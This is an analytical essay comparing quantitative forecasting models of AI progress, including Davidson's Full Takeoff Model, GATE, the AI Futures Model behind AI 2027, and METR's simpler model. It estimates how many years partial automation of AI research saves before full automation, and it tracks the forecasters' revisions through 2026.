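The evidence on the gap is weak. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, so if crossing the gap takes two more improvements of that size, it is about five orders of magnitude wide. Another argument suggests a gap of only one or two orders of magnitude. In people, a 10% larger brain goes with about five more IQ points, so a brain ten times as large would add about 120, which Davidson thinks would be enough to cross the gap. However, this extrapolates far beyond any human brain.

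*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of Davidson's report, argues that much of this evidence measures the wrong thing. The gap depends on the difference between the easiest and hardest valuable tasks for AI, whereas brain sizes show how general ability varies among people. Because AI can be far better than people at one task and useless at another, the reviewer would treat the brain-size estimate as a minimum and give more weight to differences between tasks. That would probably widen the gap, so partial automation would save more years. Davidson's published summary acknowledges that the brain comparison ignores AI's uneven abilities, but keeps four as the best guess.

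Widening the gap also lowers the compute required to automate tasks below the 20% mark, because the model spaces those tasks in proportion to the gap. With full automation fixed at 10^36 FLOP, widening the gap from four to six orders of magnitude lowers the requirement for 20% of tasks by two orders of magnitude and the requirement for 5% by 2.7. The model will therefore overstate the time saved for someone who widens the gap only because they think 20% of tasks can be automated with less compute.

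Doubling software returns, *r*, from 1.25 to 2.5 brings full automation forward by about three years, which is within Davidson's range of two to five years for less cautious assumptions about software progress. Some of these savings come from human researchers, who also make faster progress when returns are higher. If human effort grows by 25% a year, the higher *r* adds about 0.13 orders of magnitude of software progress a year even without automation. In the example at the start of this section, that alone would cut the 8 years to 6.3.

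Losses from working in parallel make progress respond more slowly when AI adds research effort. This reduces the years saved, especially if most of the help comes shortly before full automation. These losses don't change how fast software or hardware eventually improves, because Davidson estimates returns from past progress, which already reflects the losses.

Bottlenecks from tasks that AI can't do are only sixth on the list, and Davidson's summary doesn't give their effect in years. Returns to hardware research are not on the list. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that physical limits on hardware hardly affect the results if they are at least 10^25 FLOP per dollar. *GATE*'s ceiling of 10^23 FLOP a year per dollar comes to only 10^24 FLOP per dollar even if a chip runs for ten years, so this finding doesn't apply to it.

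The reviewer also warns that changing one input at a time can mislead, because an input's effect may depend on the others. For example, stronger bottlenecks should matter more when the gap is wide, since AI then spends longer doing only some of the tasks. The reviewer recommends averaging each input's effect over many values of the others and testing pairs of inputs together.

### Could the model be missing something larger?

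The reviewer's most technical objection is that the Full Takeoff Model multiplies hardware by software, so a better algorithm is worth the same factor at every scale. Transformers, however, helped large training runs more than small ones. The reviewer calculates that if training runs grow from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, multiplication underestimates the benefit of an algorithm that helps larger runs more by a factor of about 150. If progress is half an order of magnitude a year, that factor equals more than four years of progress. Such an algorithm would bring full automation forward whether people or AI found it, but AI would save more time if it helped with the discovery.

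Delays in using AI, by contrast, lengthen the transition. Davidson accounts for some of the delay by counting a task as automatable only if organisations could adapt to using AI for it within a year. The reviewer doubts that this can stand in for a real delay, because progress cannot accelerate without limit if every improvement takes some minimum time to put into use. Davidson's final estimates allow for delays by judgement, lengthening the transition by about 30% in general. They also give more probability to a transition of less than a year.

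The review also asks for tests against reality, such as starting the model in 2012 and comparing its output with the next ten years, or finding surprising predictions for around 2027. In the *Monte Carlo analysis*, AI can do 20% of software and hardware research tasks by late 2026 in only about a tenth of the simulations, and the median date for reaching 20% is 2036. By comparison, Anthropic reported that AI was completing 26% of its research and development work by August 2026.

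That figure covers one company and no chip factories, so it is not a direct test. But it suggests that progress is closer to the fast end of Davidson's range. In the model, if full automation needs relatively little compute, it tends to follow partial automation quickly, so AI can save fewer years.

### GATE has no research automation to switch off

*GATE* uses the same kind of growth equation for software and hardware as the Full Takeoff Model, but its only research input is the money spent on research, so the equation leaves out AI labour. According to a footnote, AI can't automate research in this release.

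At a given level of efficiency, a million dollars of research therefore buys the same progress whether AI can do none of the research tasks or nearly all of them. In the Full Takeoff Model, by contrast, AI adds directly to research input when it takes over research tasks.

The *GATE* paper argues that using total investment is simpler than tracking people and AI separately. It also argues that the equation can represent both traditional and more automated research, since users can lower λ, the exponent on research input, if they think human labour is the bottleneck. But λ is a constant, so it can't rise as AI takes over more tasks during a simulation.

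The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* describes both *GATE* and the Full Takeoff Model as dividing research into tasks and calculating how automating those tasks shortens timelines. This description fits the Full Takeoff Model but not *GATE*'s equations.

Partial automation can still bring full automation closer in *GATE* by raising economic output, some of which pays for chips and research. The extra output probably helps chips more than research at first. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and Davidson put AI software and hardware investment in the tens of billions in 2023. Because *GATE*'s planner knows in advance how useful AI will become, it could multiply a research budget of that size before AI increases output.

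*GATE* does not include research automation, so it gives no figure for years saved that we could compare with Davidson's seven. Switching off all automation in the model would not provide one either, since the planner would then have no reason to invest in AI. A useful comparison would let AI do the economy's tasks but stop the extra output from paying for more AI, though this would measure only the effect of the extra funding.

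In an optional part of the model, partial automation also helps by reducing investors' doubts about full automation. Suppose the planner thinks it equally likely that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, stop at 60%, or reach 100%. Once AI passes 30%, the probability of full automation rises from a third to a half, and once AI passes 60%, full automation becomes certain. Each increase gives the planner more reason to invest. The Full Takeoff Model has a simpler version of this effect, in which investment starts to grow faster once AI can do about 6% of tasks.

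### What reviewers thought of GATE

In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a reviewer praises *GATE* for modeling how income from automation funds new chip factories, and says it does this better than earlier models. But the reviewer can't tell how more capable AI would speed up research in the model, and thinks it in effect ignores superhuman speed and quality. *GATE* also doesn't include compute for experiments. Even its 95th-percentile scenario is much slower than the reviewer's median expectation, as expected if the model leaves out the main way AI would accelerate its own development.

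Epoch AI answers part of this criticism in the model's documentation. It describes the results as consequences of a set of assumptions, not as its forecasts, and recommends the model mainly for studying general patterns. It also warns that the program sometimes fails to find the best plan, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result persists. Anyone calculating years saved from two runs would need to do this, because such an error in either run could be as large as the difference between them.

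Another review published by Epoch AI is much more favourable, but questions two assumptions that affect how much partial automation helps. The first is that the elasticity of substitution stays constant, but AI may go from assisting experienced workers to supervising or replacing them. The second is that the task list is fixed. New tasks that only people can do would postpone full automation, giving AI more time to help with the research.

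This reviewer also thinks timelines could change a lot if real investors choose differently from the planner. *GATE* lets users reduce the benefit the planner expects from research, since companies don't capture all the value of their discoveries. The planner then spends less on research, so software and hardware improve more slowly. But the reviewer points out that companies competing for a monopoly may invest more than a planner would, which would bring full automation forward.

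## How many years does it save in models of coding and research skill?

The Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* depend on an estimate of the effective compute required for full automation, and much of the evidence for that estimate comes from comparisons with the brain. Newer models start from how well AI already codes or does research. They forecast nearer milestones and focus on the software loop.

The AI Futures Project forecasts three of these milestones. An Automated Coder can do all of a leading company's coding, so the company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher can do all AI research. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which corresponds to full automation of all cognitive work, is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

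### From task length to a date

The original AI Futures Model extrapolates METR's time horizon for coding tasks. The forecaster chooses how fast the horizon is doubling now, what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, and whether later doublings take more or less time than earlier ones.

Suppose the horizon is now one hour, the next doubling takes four months, and a working year has 2,000 hours. The table shows how many years it would take to reach two possible requirements.

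| Horizon required | Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (11 doublings) | 2.3 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| 125 years (18 doublings) | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15.2 |

The AI Futures Project prefers doublings that get shorter because it expects AI to eventually outperform people on coding tasks of any length, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. But METR criticises the model for depending heavily on this choice, which can move full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. When Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, tried doublings of equal length in December 2025, the date moved from 2029 to 2034.

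The forecasters also disagree about the required horizon. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median was one year and his colleague Eli Lifland's was 125 years. The AI Futures Project calculated that, with a present doubling time of 4.5 months, raising the required horizon from one year to 125 years delays full automation of coding from October 2028 to December 2029. The longer horizon requires about seven more doublings, which would take 31 months at a constant 4.5 months each. In the model they take only 14 months, because doublings get shorter and AI is already speeding up research.

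That speed-up affects the date because the model ties the horizon to effective compute, which better algorithms raise, and not to the calendar.

### From faster coding to faster research

As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks and becomes more efficient at those it can already do. The model combines human and AI coding labour using the constant-elasticity formula with strong bottlenecks (a σ of one third). It then reduces the effect of the extra labour in two ways.

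The model takes roughly the square root of total coding labour to allow for losses from working in parallel, so a hundred times as much labour makes coding about ten times as fast. Experiments also need computing power, which the model combines with coding using a σ of about 0.87. If the two had equal weight, coding ten times as fast would let researchers run 2.9 times as many experiments on the same chips. Even infinitely fast coding would speed up research only by a limited factor, which the developers put between 2 and about 200 (90% interval).

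The value of those experiments depends on research taste (judgement about what to try). A median researcher has a taste of 1 and one at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7, so each experiment by the latter is worth 3.7 times as much. AI replaces the judgement of every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average after these replacements. With these numbers and the model's assumed distribution of taste, the company's average changes as follows.

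| AI's research taste | Company's average taste, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Equal to the median researcher | 1.12 times |
| Better than 84% of researchers | 1.5 times |
| Equal to the 99.9th percentile | 3.4 times |

AI with median taste therefore helps very little. Most of the gain comes when AI is close to automating all AI research, and by then little time is left to save. The average probably understates the influence of the best researchers, who often decide what everyone else works on.

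Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by taste. The model calculates software efficiency from research effort using the usual growth equation, in which ideas get harder to find. Better software then raises effective compute, which improves both coding and taste.

### The larger speed-ups behind AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (April 2025) described a scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence within 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. Lifland said on AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

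The timeline model behind the scenario predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, a slightly harder milestone than the Automated Coder. With median settings, the version based on time horizons predicted January 2027, or September 2028 if every doubling of the time horizon took equally long. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model predicted the same milestone for December 2031. The developers divided the five-year difference between January 2027 and December 2031 roughly as follows.

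| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of automation before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input to research | 1 year |

Smaller speed-ups from partial automation therefore account for about two of the five years. The earlier model left out ideas getting harder to find, so it assumed that if AI permanently doubled research effort, software would permanently improve twice as fast. It also gave AI too large a speed-up on the way to the milestone. Halfway there, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, the speed-up was supposed to be midway between its starting and final values on a logarithmic scale. If it started at 1.1 and ended at 10, it would already be 3.3 by then. About half of the reduction in these intermediate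 speed-ups came from fixing a bug.

Including experiment compute also makes AI's coding help less valuable, so up to three of the five years could come from a lower estimate of what partial automation achieves. New evidence that time horizons had grown more slowly than expected accounted for only about 0.6 years.

The developers did not publish a run of either model without research automation. But if their breakdown is right, partial automation saved at least about two years more in the old model than in the new one.

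### The 2026 revisions

The forecasts were already getting later before the new model. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's stated median was 2028 as of April 2025 and December 2030 as of January 2026. These dates are for AGI or an intelligence explosion, not for full automation of coding.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that quantitative measures of progress were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July after more data came in.

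The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and moved Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. At least part of the change came from evidence about time horizons. In December, Kokotajlo had treated a doubling time of about four months as a faster alternative to his main setting, but by April it was his median estimate. The model is quite sensitive to this number. Raising it from 4 to 4.5 months moves its forecast for full automation of coding four months later.

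In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways of estimating when coding will be fully automated, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up coding. It gave the most weight to coding speed-ups. The simple version of this method assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

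The date depends on uncertain inputs. It would be May 2029 if the present speed-up were only 1.2, and November 2027 if the excess doubled every 3.5 months, as the AI Futures Project calculated from surveys of Anthropic's staff. A large speed-up doesn't mean AI can work without people. Under Amdahl's law, AI could make coding 20 times as fast while people still did 5% of the work.

The August update also corrected how the model treats AI's current contribution to progress. Earlier versions, when fitted to current trends, assumed that AI was not yet speeding up progress. The developers found that this made the forecasts too early, because it understated the effective compute behind recent gains. Despite these changes, their forecasts moved only slightly.

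### The November surprise

The largest change followed METR's November assessment of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from the assessment's central estimates that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is slightly higher than the 1.6 calculated earlier because it assumes an acceleration of 2 instead of 1.9. In August, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4%.

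All the forecasters now expect full automation of AI research in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows progress much. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

This revision came mainly from new evidence about the speed-up itself. In 2025, the developers delayed their forecast by about two years because they thought they had overestimated the effect of partial automation. A year later, METR's estimate suggested that their new model underestimated it. The developers have not settled on an explanation for the error.

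They used several methods to make the new forecast.

| Method | Full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on the share of its work that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

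The linear extrapolation continues the recent pace without further acceleration, so we can use it to estimate the time saved. September 2027 is about ten months after the update. At 1.7 times the pace without AI, those ten months contain 17 months of ordinary progress, so AI saves about seven months. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, it would speed up progress by a factor of 1.33 and save about three months. Neither estimate includes time saved before November.

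The AI Futures Model gives an earlier date partly because it includes further acceleration from automation. But the simulations that match METR's estimate also tend to start with better research taste, so automation explains only part of the difference. When the developers also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the model's date moves later, because the speed-up grows more slowly in simulations that match both figures.

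In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. An AI that can do all AI research may still need data from other fields before it can do all cognitive work, and that data could be slow to collect. METR's estimate doesn't show how long that would take.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of time horizons with data from inside companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from METR's tests and models' benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. A forecaster can allow for the gap by requiring a longer horizon on METR's tests, and Lifland's requirement of 125 years instead of one year leaves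 a lot of room for it. But if real-work horizons also grow more slowly, raising the requirement is not enough.

Davidson still considers METR's evidence a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner. But if full automation is closer, AI has less time to shorten the timeline further.

### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model had 33 parameters when Thomas Kwa published a version with eight for METR in February 2026. It doesn't use time horizons. Its main equation is

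dS/dt = (L / (1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

*S* is software efficiency, *L* is the number of human researchers and *C* is computing power. The factor 1/(1−f) is the speed-up from Amdahl's law when AI does a share *f* of the tasks. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and computing power matter, and β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find.

The other equation gives the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

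f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

*E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* determines how quickly that share rises as effective compute grows. At the midpoint of METR's range for *v*, effective compute has to grow about 17-fold to raise the share from 50% to 73%. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it, so people always do some of the tasks.

Kwa chose both this assumption and Amdahl's law to be conservative. He also assumed that capability doesn't grow faster than exponentially unless its inputs do. On the other hand, he used the Cobb-Douglas formula for labour and computing power, which has weaker bottlenecks than the AI Futures Model.

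The model starts in January 2026, with software efficiency growing fivefold a year. Until 2029, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and staff numbers double each year, and then both grow more slowly. The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in the second half of 2032. By 2035, most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times as much research output. The date of 99% automation depends most on β and *v*, and in Kwa's tests it moved beyond 2036 only when both were unfavourable. Kwa doubts that the model can be tested on earlier data, because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

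METR's published results don't include a run without automation, but its equations are simple enough to calculate one. The calculation below uses the midpoints of METR's ranges. In the run without automation, AI becomes able to do the same tasks at the same level of effective compute as in the run with automation, but people continue to do all of them. The right-hand column shows the results when labour's share of the combined weight of labour and computing power is raised to 55%, as in Greenblatt's formula.

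| | Labour's share 24% (METR's midpoint) | Labour's share 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% automation, with AI's help | Early 2033 | Late 2032 |
| 99% automation, without AI's help | Late 2033 | Early 2035 |
| Years saved | 0.8 | 2.3 |

With METR's values, partial automation saves only about ten months. At 99% automation, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour, but because labour has a low weight, this makes research only 2.6 times as productive. Most of the progress comes from growth in computing power, which continues with or without partial automation.

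METR found that labour's share has only a modest effect on the date, and this calculation shows the same. Raising the share to 55% moves the date with AI's help by about four months, because computing power and effective labour both grow fast, but it nearly triples the years saved. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about this model's date without knowing how much of the progress depends on AI doing research.

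### The models compared

The table includes models that forecast a date, with the biological anchors framework as a baseline. The savings are not directly comparable because the models have different starting times and end points.

| Model | End point | Loops included | Speed-up before the end point | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Transformative AI | None | None | None |
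| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | All cognitive work | Software, hardware, economic output | About 2.4 times on average, from 20% of tasks onwards | About 7 in the best-guess scenario |
| *GATE* (2025) | All tasks in the economy | Economic output | None from AI doing research | Unknown |
| AI 2027 timeline model (April 2025) | Superhuman coder | Software | Larger than in the AI Futures Model | Unknown, but about 2 more than in the AI Futures Model |
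| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Coding, then AI research and all cognitive work | Software | Limited by experiments and research taste | Unknown |
| METR's simpler model (February 2026) | 99% of AI research | Software | 1.3 to 2 times for labour in January 2026, rising to 100 times | 0.8, or 2.3 if labour has a higher weight (calculated above) |
| AI Futures Project's linear extrapolation (November 2026) | AI research | None beyond the present speed-up | 1.7 times for overall progress | 0.6 from November 2026 onwards (calculated above) |
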